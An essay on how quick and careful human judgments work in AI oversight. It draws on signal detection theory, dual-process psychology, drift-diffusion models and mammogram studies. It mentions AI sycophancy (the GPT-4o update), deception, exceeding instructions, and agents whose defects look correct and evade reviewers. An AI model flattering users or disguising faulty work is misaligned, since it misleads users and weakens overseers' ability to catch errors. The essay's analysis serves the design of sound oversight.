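# Quick reactions and careful judgments in the human oversight of AI

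## What human overseers judge, and how their judgments are scored

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of AI as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they divide it into monitoring and intervening. By "deliberate" they mean that an organisation has assigned somebody the job, though that person may still decide in seconds. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Some overseers work close to the system, like a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report, while others work at a greater distance, like a designer who watches a model's accuracy drift over many cases and eventually retrains it.

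Overseers hope to catch misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct by an AI system that its developers or users would reject if they understood it. Examples include deception, flattery and exceeding instructions. The condition "if they understood it" matters because people often like flattery in the moment. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the small group of users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout.

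An oversight signal is a human judgment used to train, correct, approve or stop an AI system. The judgment can be quick, made within seconds or a few minutes without research or extended reasoning, or careful, made after extended reasoning, checking or discussion. Which kind catches more misaligned behaviour depends first on what the person has to judge.

### Four jobs

Rating outputs for training is the oversight job with the widest reach. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People cannot rate millions of outputs, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings, and use its predictions as the training score. In OpenAI's description of the process, the language model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more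 likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the answer, and the April 2025 update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. One careless click does little harm, but if most raters share an error, training can spread it to every later conversation.

In the second job, a person approves the actions of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can pause before an action and ask the user for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. Users refuse 3% of these requests, compared with 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents. In August 2026, Anthropic began to make an automated check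 the default for many users, so software now makes a large share of the decisions about single actions.

Other people judge the whole model before release, and can delay or block the launch if it is bad. OpenAI says it tests models with automated test sets, trials with a small share of users, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Its experienced staff also have long conversations with each candidate model to get a feel for it, which the company calls "vibe checks".

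The fourth job is judging answers that the judge cannot check. Researchers imitate it by giving an AI system something that the judge lacks. In a consultancy, one AI argues for one answer and a human decides whether it is right. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. An everyday version is the shopping experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where the chatbot has the full table of product features and the customer has to ask for them. This job overlaps with the others, since a programmer who approves a command without understanding it is also judging something that he or she cannot check.

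### Three meanings of "fast" and "slow"

A "slow" judgment can mean one that took a long time, one that the person reasoned through instead of following an impression, or one for which the person had more information or tools, such as a search engine, a test result or knowledge of how things turned out. A judgment can be slow in one of these senses but not the others, so ranking these jobs from fast to slow to see which end works better can be misleading.

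Response time is easier to measure than the mental process behind an answer, so researchers have often used it as a stand-in. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, describe dual-process theory, in which a stimulus triggers one type of processing by itself, while another type uses working memory and can override the first. If the theory is right, intuitive answers should tend to come sooner, but an answer that comes sooner is not necessarily intuitive. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, showed that inferring intuition from speed can go badly wrong.

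Researchers had 25 people make 70 choices each between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones about 3.1, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other. Participants chose selfishly 64% of the time, so the selfish option was more often the easy pick, and the speed difference alone doesn't show that selfishness is the intuitive response. The researchers then repeated a well-known experiment on cooperation and, by varying the price of being generous, could reproduce the original speed difference, remove it or reverse it.

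Speed partly reflects how easy the case is. A database engineer who refuses a deletion command within three seconds may have analysed it properly. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* also repeats a point from earlier critics, that the faster of two groups may still be taking long enough to deliberate.

A long pause doesn't guarantee reflection either. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each invite a tempting wrong answer. The time people took correlated only weakly with their accuracy. Part of the reason may be that people don't always use the time to reconsider. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) warns that when experiments ask for one answer under time pressure and then a second without it, participants may be reluctant to give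 up their first choice. An overseer with the same reluctance could spend ten minutes justifying an initial reaction.

Discussions of fast and slow judgments most easily overlook differences in the information people have when they judge. In the shopping study, Liang and colleagues asked people to rate a chatbot twice, once after they had decided whether to buy and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. For a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction fell from 3.74 to 2.65 on a five-point scale. The new information lowered the ratings, and the extra time to think was apparently not enough to do so by itself. A comparison group followed the same two steps with a chatbot whose training had taken simulated outcomes into account, and their average rating hardly moved, from 3.69 to 3.71.

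Effort alone does not give overseers the information they lack. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents whose work could contain silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied a great deal. Gaube and colleagues offer a useful way to sort such failures, by asking whether the relevant cue was available to the overseer, whether the overseer noticed it, and whether the overseer interpreted it correctly. More time could help with noticing and interpreting, but it helps with availability only if the overseer uses it to obtain the cue.

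This makes many comparisons of quick and careful judgment hard to interpret. If an experimenter gives one group thirty seconds and another group an hour and a search engine, and the second group does better, the experimenter can't tell whether the extra time or the search engine was responsible.

### Hits, false alarms and suspicion

Comparing overseers requires cases known to be good or bad. An overseer's hit rate is the share of bad cases they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of good cases they flag. Either rate is nearly useless alone, because an overseer could get a perfect hit rate by flagging everything or a false-alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing.

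Signal detection theory, which grew up in the study of perception, puts the two together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory supposes that each case gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Bad cases give more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the overseer flags whatever passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average bad case and the average good case, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, marks where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

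d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. An overseer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of 0. A d′ of 0 means that the overseer flags good and bad cases equally often. A positive criterion belongs to someone who needs a lot of evidence before flagging, a negative one to someone who flags readily. (The formulas assume that good and bad cases have equally wide spreads, which real cases may not.)

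No single criterion is correct. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes, observers can adjust it to the payoffs of hits and false alarms, and a hospital that fears missing a haemorrhage has good reason to accept more false alarms. A shift in the criterion can be mistaken for a gain in sensitivity because both can raise the hit rate.

Research on misinformation has had this problem. Bad News is a browser game in which players spread false stories to learn the techniques used to spread them, and early evaluations found that players trusted false headlines less afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reviews a re-analysis that separated the two quantities. In all but two of its data sets, players had become more sceptical of news in general and no better at telling true from false. In one exception, the true headlines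 were so familiar that trust in them was near its maximum from the start. In the other, the experimenters had used different headlines before and after the game without swapping the sets between groups, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar study with the swap, on 150 Indian participants, the ability to tell true from false did not improve significantly.

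Training does seem to improve discrimination, though the gains can be small. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, briefed people on common persuasion strategies and reminded them that a persuasive claim can still be true. In an experiment with 749 US adults, the briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale when the claims were unfamiliar, and it did not change belief in true claims. Across all claims, the gain was not statistically significant. Training people to spot AI-generated images has often made them distrust real photographs as well, but *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that a short course by experts raised accuracy on real images.

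Automated overseers can show the same pattern in an extreme form. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors. But as the researchers attached longer accounts of how each recommendation was made, one model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Scored only on the errors it caught, that model would have looked nearly perfect. People may well react differently to long explanations, but the arithmetic for scoring their judgments is the same.

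Published figures often include only one of the two rates needed to calculate d′. Anthropic reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. Only 143 refused it, a hit rate of 13.6%. Calculating d′ also requires the rate at which the same testers refused harmless commands. The 3% refusal rate from ordinary use can't be substituted, because it comes from other people and presumably includes some correct refusals.

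### An invented example: 1,000 agent actions

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad. One reviewer spends ten seconds on each action and another spends ten minutes.

| Invented figures | Quick reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 40% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 10% |
| Bad actions caught, of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| False alarms, of 980 good actions | 49 | 98 |
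| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| Criterion, c | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Time for all 1,000 actions | 2.8 hours | 167 hours |

For the quick reviewer, z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′, the difference between them, is 1.39. The same calculation gives 1.81 for the careful reviewer, who tells good actions from bad more accurately. But the careful reviewer also catches more bad actions partly by flagging actions more readily. If the quick reviewer kept a d′ of 1.39 but flagged 10% of good actions, the hit rate would rise to about 54%, or 11 catches. So about three of the careful reviewer's six extra catches come from a lower threshold, and about three come from better discrimination.

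Accuracy would be a very poor way to score these reviewers. The quick reviewer is right about 94% of the actions and the careful one about 90%, but a person who approved all 1,000 without reading them would be right about 98% and would catch none of the bad ones.

In 2.8 hours, the careful reviewer gets through about 17 randomly chosen actions and catches 0.2 bad ones on average, while the quick reviewer catches 8. The method that is better per case can therefore be worse per hour. Switching from quick to careful review of everything takes about 27 additional hours for each additional catch, which may be worthwhile if the bad action would have deleted customer records, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file. The 2.8-hour comparison also assumes that the careful reviewer's actions are chosen at random. In two-stage review, a quick first pass is used to select which cases get the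 ten-minute review.

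## How a judgment changes as a person thinks longer

The invented example assumed that the careful reviewer told good actions from bad more accurately than the quick one. Psychologists have studied whether real people become more accurate as they think longer, mostly using logic puzzles, moral dilemmas and news headlines. These differ a lot from AI outputs, but the experiments have the big advantage that researchers recorded each person's judgment of a case within seconds and again after reflection.

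### The older theory: intuition proposes and deliberation corrects

Imagine an event with 995 IT technicians and 5 professional boxers. You hear that one person there is strong. Is that person more likely to be a technician or a boxer? Many people say boxer, although there are 199 technicians for every boxer and plenty of technicians are strong.

In the older form of dual-process theory, the fast, automatic process matches "strong" to a stereotype and comes up with "boxer". The slower process can then take the numbers into account and change the answer to "technician". Since people avoid mental effort, the slower process often never starts, and the answer stays "boxer". Psychologists call this the default-interventionist view. Daniel Kahneman made it famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where he called the two processes System 1 and System 2.

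Bago and De Neys (2017) pointed out in *Fast logic?* that the theory implies people who end up with "technician" should have thought "boxer" first. Earlier experiments hadn't really tested this. They had found that correct answers took longer than wrong ones, and that people with only two seconds to answer made more errors than people with unlimited time. But both results could also come from people who deliberated from the start and never considered the wrong answer.

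If the older theory is right, first impressions need revision, and an overseer who misses problems mainly needs more time. But if most good judgments are good from the start, overseers will mostly use extra time to confirm what they already thought.

### Recording the first answer and the second

The two-response method tests the order directly. In the strictest of Bago and De Neys's four experiments, participants began each trial with two seconds to memorise a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid. A problem like the one about the boxers then appeared line by line, with the numbers and the question last. Once the question appeared, they had three seconds to click on an answer, and the background turned yellow after two seconds as a warning. They then rated their confidence, saw the same problem again, and gave a second answer with no time limit.

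The three-second deadline was based on the response times of a separate group of 52 people, who only read the problems and clicked on an answer at random. They took 2.9 seconds on average for the stereotype problems and 2.6 for a set of logic problems, so the deadline leaves hardly any time beyond reading. The dots occupy the working memory that deliberation is supposed to need. In this experiment people had to remember the dots until after the second answer, but later studies usually lift the burden before then so that people can reflect freely. The other three experiments used the deadline alone, the dots alone, or just an instruction to answer quickly.

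The four experiments had 419 participants in total. Besides the stereotype problems, they judged syllogisms, short arguments whose conclusion could be believable without following from the premises, such as "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers". The table averages the four experiments and covers only the problems where the tempting answer is wrong.

| First answer, then final answer | Stereotype problems | Syllogisms |
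|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong, then right | 10% | 6% |
| Right, then wrong | 3% | 4% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 57% | 48% |

Reflection raised accuracy from about 33% to 40% on the stereotype problems and from about 46% to 48% on the syllogisms. It corrected some mistakes and introduced a few, but people were most often wrong both before and after reflecting. Of the correct final answers, 75% on the stereotype problems and 88% on the syllogisms had been correct from the start.

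The correct first answers to the stereotype problems don't appear to be lucky guesses. On easy versions, where the stereotype and the numbers favour the same answer, people were right more than 90% of the time at the first attempt, so they weren't clicking at random. Luck is harder to rule out for the syllogisms, since 46% is close to what a coin toss would give. Still, the average participant showed the same pattern on 74% of the syllogisms, which is more consistency than one would expect from guessing.

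Some people may also have deliberated within the three seconds. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, concedes that no experiment can rule this out, because the theory doesn't specify how long deliberation takes. But the memory task should have made such deliberation harder, and it did not reduce the share of people who were right both times.

People who gave the same answer twice rated themselves very confident both times, whether they were right or wrong. Those who changed their answers had been less confident at first and spent longer on the second answer. This may be the most worrying result for anyone designing a review process, because it means a reviewer who has confidently missed a problem is unlikely to make much use of extra time.

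Deliberation can still improve accuracy. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which limits on deliberation lowered accuracy on a wide range of classic problems from 62% to 52%. The gain from deliberation is worthwhile, though people got more than half of the answers right even when it was limited.

Differences between people also show up mostly in the first answer. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with being right immediately and at only 0.22 with correcting a mistake afterwards. Training can improve the first answer. In *Adieu Bias* (2024), Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues gave 70 French speakers three practice problems of each of three types and briefly explained the right solution after each one. Another 77 people practised without explanations. Immediately afterwards, most of the trained group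 got new problems of the same types right in their fast first answer. This suggests that spending an hour teaching overseers what a known kind of defect looks like could help more than giving them an extra minute on every case. The study doesn't show whether the training would help with a new kind of defect.

### Competing intuitions

Wim De Neys, a psychologist at the French research agency CNRS, has revised the theory to fit these results. In his version, a problem can trigger several intuitions at once, some of them logically sound. The word "strong" suggests a boxer, while the numbers 995 and 5 suggest a technician. Adults have practised with proportions since school, so the technician can also come to mind without effort. Practice makes some intuitions stronger than others, and people usually follow the strongest.

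The revision also solves a puzzle about how people know when to deliberate. In the older theory, deliberation is supposed to start when the intuitive answer conflicts with the answer that deliberation would give. But a person would have to deliberate already to know what that answer is. De Neys's solution is that the conflict arises between intuitions. He suggests a simple formula for the resulting uncertainty:

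U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions, each between 0 and 1. The person starts to deliberate when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls back below it.

To see how this could work in oversight, suppose that an agent's tidy summary gives a programmer an intuition of strength 0.9 that a change is fine, while an odd file name gives an intuition of strength 0.2 that something is off. U is then 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, the programmer approves the change without further thought, despite having noticed the file name. If experience had made the second intuition as strong as 0.7, U would be 0.8 and the programmer would stop to think. (The numbers are invented, and nobody can yet measure an intuition on this scale.)

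Even then the programmer might not find the problem. Deliberation can suppress an intuition or work out a new answer, but it can also produce reasons for the answer the person already favours. If the programmer thinks of a harmless explanation for the file name, the suspicion weakens, U drops, and the deliberation ends. This looks like a careful review from the outside, but the formula does not account for whether the explanation is true.

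In *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, Valerjev and Dujmović (2023) set one stereotype against another. For instance, they described someone from a group of mathematicians and basketball players as both very tall and very intelligent. The conflict seemed to make no difference in their first experiment. In a second, they balanced the strength of the favoured answer, and people facing a conflict took longer and felt less confident. Two conflicting gut feelings can apparently slow a person down even when no formal logic is involved.

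However, the "logically sound" intuitions may not always come from logic. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* (Ferreira, Soro and colleagues, 2022) tested versions of the stereotype problem in which the group sizes are irrelevant. For example, a group has 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, but the person described was chosen from the first day of interviews, which included equal numbers of both. Participants often relied on the group sizes anyway, and hesitated as if these really conflicted with the stereotype. So some people who get the standard problem right may just be choosing the larger group out of habit. A code reviewer could make the same kind of mistake by trusting a long list of passed tests that don't cover the code in question.

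### Moral dilemmas and news headlines

Dual-process theorists have applied the same ideas to moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five. In the older theory, people intuitively refuse to kill, and need to deliberate before they accept it as a way to save more people. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) describes two-response experiments that contradict this, including work De Neys published with Bago in 2019. In the vast majority of cases, people whose final choice was to save the larger number had already made that choice in their first response, which they gave under a deadline while keeping a pattern in memory.

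Reflection can also have the opposite effect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

These dilemmas have no known correct answers, so the experiments can show how stable people's judgments are, but not whether the second judgment was better. De Neys warns against assuming that it must have been. His example is the question of whether (32 − 8) / 4 leaves a remainder. A person can do the calculation, or notice that all the numbers are even and guess that there is no remainder. On problems where this shortcut works, people with lower cognitive capacity did better than people with higher capacity, who more often did the full calculation and made mistakes.

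Some oversight judgments, such as whether a chatbot should have refused a borderline request, resemble the dilemmas. Others have a right answer, and for these the best comparison is probably an experiment on news headlines, where reflection clearly helped. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) showed 1,012 Americans 16 headlines that had circulated on social media, half true and half false, and asked whether each accurately described an actual event. One group answered within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, then answered again without these constraints. A comparison group answered once and took as long as they liked.

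After reflection, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The regression results imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by roughly a third. In signal detection terms, the hit rate (false headlines rejected) rose and the false-alarm rate (true headlines rejected) stayed about the same, so people had become better at telling the two apart and not merely more suspicious. In an earlier test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, participants also told true from false better after reflection.

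Participants favoured headlines that suited their party, but they did so just as much in their quick answers as in their considered ones. Some researchers had expected more thinking to make Democrats and Republicans more partisan, because they believed people use deliberation to defend their political side.

When a headline went against their politics, people in the comparison group, who answered only once, did better than people who gave a quick answer and then reflected. The quick answer apparently influenced the later one. Asking reviewers for an instant verdict first might therefore make their considered verdict worse.

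Reflection helped with headlines but very little with the stereotype problems, perhaps because people know a good deal about what politicians and celebrities are likely to do, and a few more seconds let them use that knowledge. If so, reflection should help less where people's background beliefs are inaccurate. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) gave Americans arguments for and against human-caused warming. Some had to judge each argument within 28 seconds while remembering dots, and others had no such constraints. The judgments of people without these constraints were closer to what they already believed about the climate, whether or not those beliefs were accurate.

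This can be rational, since a stranger's argument that contradicts something you have good reason to believe is often wrong. But it means that thinking longer makes a judgment depend more on what the person already believed, which would be a problem if an overseer began with mistaken trust in the system. Prior leanings also mattered in the second experiment of *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies* (2022), where deliberation made beliefs about unfamiliar conspiracy theories more accurate, but only among people who leaned strongly for or against conspiracy theories in general.

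### Are there two systems at all?

Many psychologists doubt that quick and careful judgments come from separate systems. Two-system theories usually describe System 1 as fast, effortless, unconscious and associative, and System 2 as slow, effortful, conscious and rule-based, but these properties don't reliably occur together. *Do intuitive and deliberate judgments rely on two distinct neural systems?* describes a rival proposal in which both kinds of judgment follow rules, often the same ones. According to *Beyond the Surface*, most people can weigh several pieces of information against each other in under three seconds, which was thought to require deliberation.

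In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people each make 60 choices between two stocks, based on predictions from four experts whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. Half were told to decide quickly and intuitively, and the rest to take their time and reflect. The reflective group took 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 for the quick group, and chose the better-supported stock 91% of the time, compared with 87%. Yet the same type of model, in which pieces of information influence one another until a consistent picture emerges, best described most people in both groups. There was no sign that the reflective group had switched to step-by-step calculation.

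The study used one simple task, and Forst and Glöckner acknowledge that harder tasks may involve different processes. *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, a 2023 reply defending two systems, accepts that moral dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one, but maintains that studies of people with brain lesions still point to distinct emotional and rational processes.

The dispute may matter less for oversight than it seems to, because even if a single process produces both kinds of judgment, one can still ask what happens when a person lets it run longer. A simple mathematical model describes this.

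### What extra caution does to accuracy

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two answers as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and moves up and down at random, but with an average tendency v, the drift, towards one side. When it reaches +a the person gives the right answer, and when it reaches −a the wrong one. A cautious person has a large a, and so waits for more evidence before answering. With one unit of noise per unit of time, the results are:

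P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If v is 0.5 and a is 1, then 2av is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of a right answer is 1/1.37, or 73%. The table shows what happens when the person becomes twice as cautious, first with helpful evidence and then with misleading evidence. The units of time are arbitrary.

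| Evidence | Drift v | Caution a | Right answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Helpful | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Misleading | −0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.92 |
| Misleading | −0.5 | 2 | 12% | 3.05 |

When the evidence is helpful, the cautious person takes about three times as long and makes fewer than half as many mistakes. Raising a again, from 2 to 3, brings diminishing returns, since accuracy rises only to 95% while the average time increases to 5.43.

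A negative drift represents a wrong output that looks right, such as a false answer with convincing citations. A hasty person sometimes judges such an output correctly because random noise carries the total to the correct side. Waiting longer averages out the noise, so a cautious person is wrong more often. More time therefore helps only when the available evidence points the right way. The average decision time is the same whether the evidence points the right way or the wrong way, so a manager couldn't tell the two situations apart by timing decisions. Slow answers do suggest weak evidence, however, and some training methods use this.

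Consider again 1,000 agent actions, of which 20 are bad, but suppose that the bad ones look exactly like the good ones. The evidence then drifts towards "fine" at a rate of 0.5 for every action. A reviewer with a caution of 1 flags 27% of all actions and catches about 5 of the 20 bad ones by luck. A reviewer with a caution of 2 flags 12% and catches about 2. Overall accuracy rises from 72% to 87% because there are far fewer false alarms. But d′ is zero for both reviewers, since neither can tell good actions from bad, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the extra time had improved the reviewer's judgment.

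Some real bad actions will look suspicious and others will look fine. If the drift is equally strong in both groups, extra caution raises the hit rate only when more than half of the bad actions look suspicious. An AI system that has learned to make its mistakes look convincing would lower that share.

This simple version of the model leaves out a great deal. It starts everyone at zero, but a reviewer who trusts the agent may start most of the way to approval. It also keeps the drift constant, but Forst and Glöckner note that people tend to reinterpret the evidence as they decide, making it fit the option they are leaning towards. This tendency can get worse when people do their own research. Forst and Glöckner also found no difference in confidence between their two groups, although a difference in caution alone would usually produce one.

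The model's most important omission is the search for new evidence. A person in the model can only wait for more of the same kind of evidence, while a real overseer can run a test, open the cited source or ask a colleague. If a test exposes the defect, the drift might change from −0.5 to 0.5. A reviewer with a caution of 1 would then be right 73% of the time after 0.92 units of thinking, plus the time the test took. Without the test, a reviewer who thought for 3.05 units would be right 12% of the time.

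## When a first impression carries information

In the drift-diffusion model, people need little time when the evidence strongly favours the right answer. If the drift, which measures the strength of that evidence, is 2 instead of 0.5, a reviewer with a caution of 1 is right 98% of the time instead of 73%, and takes about half as long. Long practice might raise the drift for experts, so that they quickly notice things a beginner would miss even after an hour. But beginners also have strong first impressions, and so do people whose experience has taught them nothing useful.

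### What skilled intuition needs

As a young man, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet his feeling of insight stayed as strong as before. The psychologist Gary Klein, by contrast, studied fire crew commanders who made good decisions but rarely compared options. They usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem.

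*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Kahneman and Klein, examines when intuition is reliable. The two had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They use the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings up a memory that supplies the answer. This produces good judgments only when the environment contains cues that reliably go with the outcome and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

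People can meet these conditions without knowing what they have learned. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

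An environment can be regular and still uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn to recognise favourable bets. Kahneman and Klein argue that nobody can learn to do this for the future price of a single stock, because the current price already reflects whatever the public could know.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in the early 20th century who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands, and so gave them the disease. Each new case presumably made him trust his hunches more. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback like this "wicked".

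Skill at one task may not carry over to a related one. Auditors can be expert at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, programmers who have spent years finding honest mistakes may not be prepared to oversee a coding agent that has learned to make faulty code look right.

Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people tend to feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. The confident errors in the two-response experiments also suggest this. How often an overseer has judged similar cases and then found out the answer is a more useful guide than how sure the overseer feels.

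Practice can also change which way of thinking works better. In *Time Is Money*, deliberation led to better financial decisions in a first study. But in a game about managing debts, players who relied on intuition improved more with experience than those who deliberated.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer come fairly close to meeting both conditions. They read thousands of images a year and learn from biopsies whether a suspicion was right, although they may not find out about a missed cancer for years.

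Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, showed 200 mammograms to 23 breast specialists for half a second each. A white shape then covered the image, and the specialists rated how abnormal it had looked on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If good and bad cases have equally wide bell curves, the AUC can be converted to and from sensitivity:

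AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ is the reverse of z, and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

When the image contained a cancer, the median AUC was 0.81, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.26. The specialists also did better than chance on images of the healthy breast of women who had cancer in the other one, with an AUC of roughly 0.65. Most surprisingly, 20 of the 23 specialists scored above 0.5 on images taken at an earlier screening, before the cancer had left any visible sign. This effect remained after the researchers removed the two images with the highest ratings.

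The signal was very small, though, with a median AUC of 0.555, or a d′ of about 0.2. At that sensitivity, a reader who flagged 10% of the normal images would flag only about 14% of the images from women who later developed cancer.

This ability seems to require expertise. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, gave 23 psychology students a short introduction to mammograms and had them rate 80 images. The students performed at chance when they saw each image for half a second, and still performed at chance when they could look as long as they liked. They may have been judging by how dense the tissue looked, which was misleading in this set. (They had instructions to go by their first impression and took only about four seconds, so the experiment can't show what an hour of study would have done for them.)

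Removing the time limit made little difference to radiologists either. One group of 16 saw the images for half a second, while another group of 11 looked for as long as they chose, about 5.5 seconds on average. The group without a time limit had a somewhat higher d′ but not a reliably higher AUC. The comparison is rough, because different people took part in different years and the half-second group saw both breasts at once. The group without a time limit also wasn't reading the images carefully, because Raat and colleagues had told the radiologists not to search the image, and a routine screening examination takes over two minutes.

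*Global processing provides malignancy evidence* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2021) offers the best comparison between a glimpse and a careful reading. The same 19 radiologists judged 60 cases after a half-second glimpse and also under normal working conditions. Their average AUC was 0.77 for the glimpse and 0.90 for the normal reading, which correspond to d′ values of about 1.05 and 1.77. Measured by d′, the glimpse provided more than half the sensitivity in a tiny fraction of the time, but anyone choosing between them would want the normal reading.

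The glimpse may still add something to the full reading. Among the cancer cases, glimpse ratings and careful ratings were practically uncorrelated (0.01). Multiplying them together raised the AUC for 17 of the 19 radiologists, with an average gain of about 3% across all 19. Part of this gain may arise because the careful ratings had only five steps, so the glimpse could separate cases that a radiologist had rated the same. A finer careful rating might have done that too. Among the normal cases, a more suspicious glimpse went with a slightly more suspicious careful rating, so first impressions may also cause some false alarms.

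### How far one hunch can be trusted

An ability that shows up on average may be of little use in judging a single case. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) showed 39 radiologists the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart, for half a second each time. Radiologists who were good at telling cancers from normal images in one round tended to be good at it in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. But they often gave the same image a different rating. The median weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement. Different radiologists agreed with one another even less, with an intraclass correlation of 0.31, where 1 is also perfect.

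The noise largely disappears when many people judge the same image. If one reader's rating has a reliability r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k readers:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.31 and k at 39, R is about 0.95, close to the observed agreement of 0.96 between the average ratings from the two rounds. With five readers, R would be about 0.69. But averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person, so if every reader finds the same harmless texture alarming, the average will be consistently wrong.

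A strong hunch that something was wrong was more informative than the absence of one. The images came in equal numbers from four categories, so 20 images picked at random would include, on average, 5 cancers and 5 normal images. The 20 images that a radiologist found most suspicious included an average of 11 cancers and 2 normal images. The 20 least suspicious included 5 cancers and 4 normal images, about the same as random picking would give. The researchers advise radiologists to take a strong hunch seriously and to keep searching when they don't have one.

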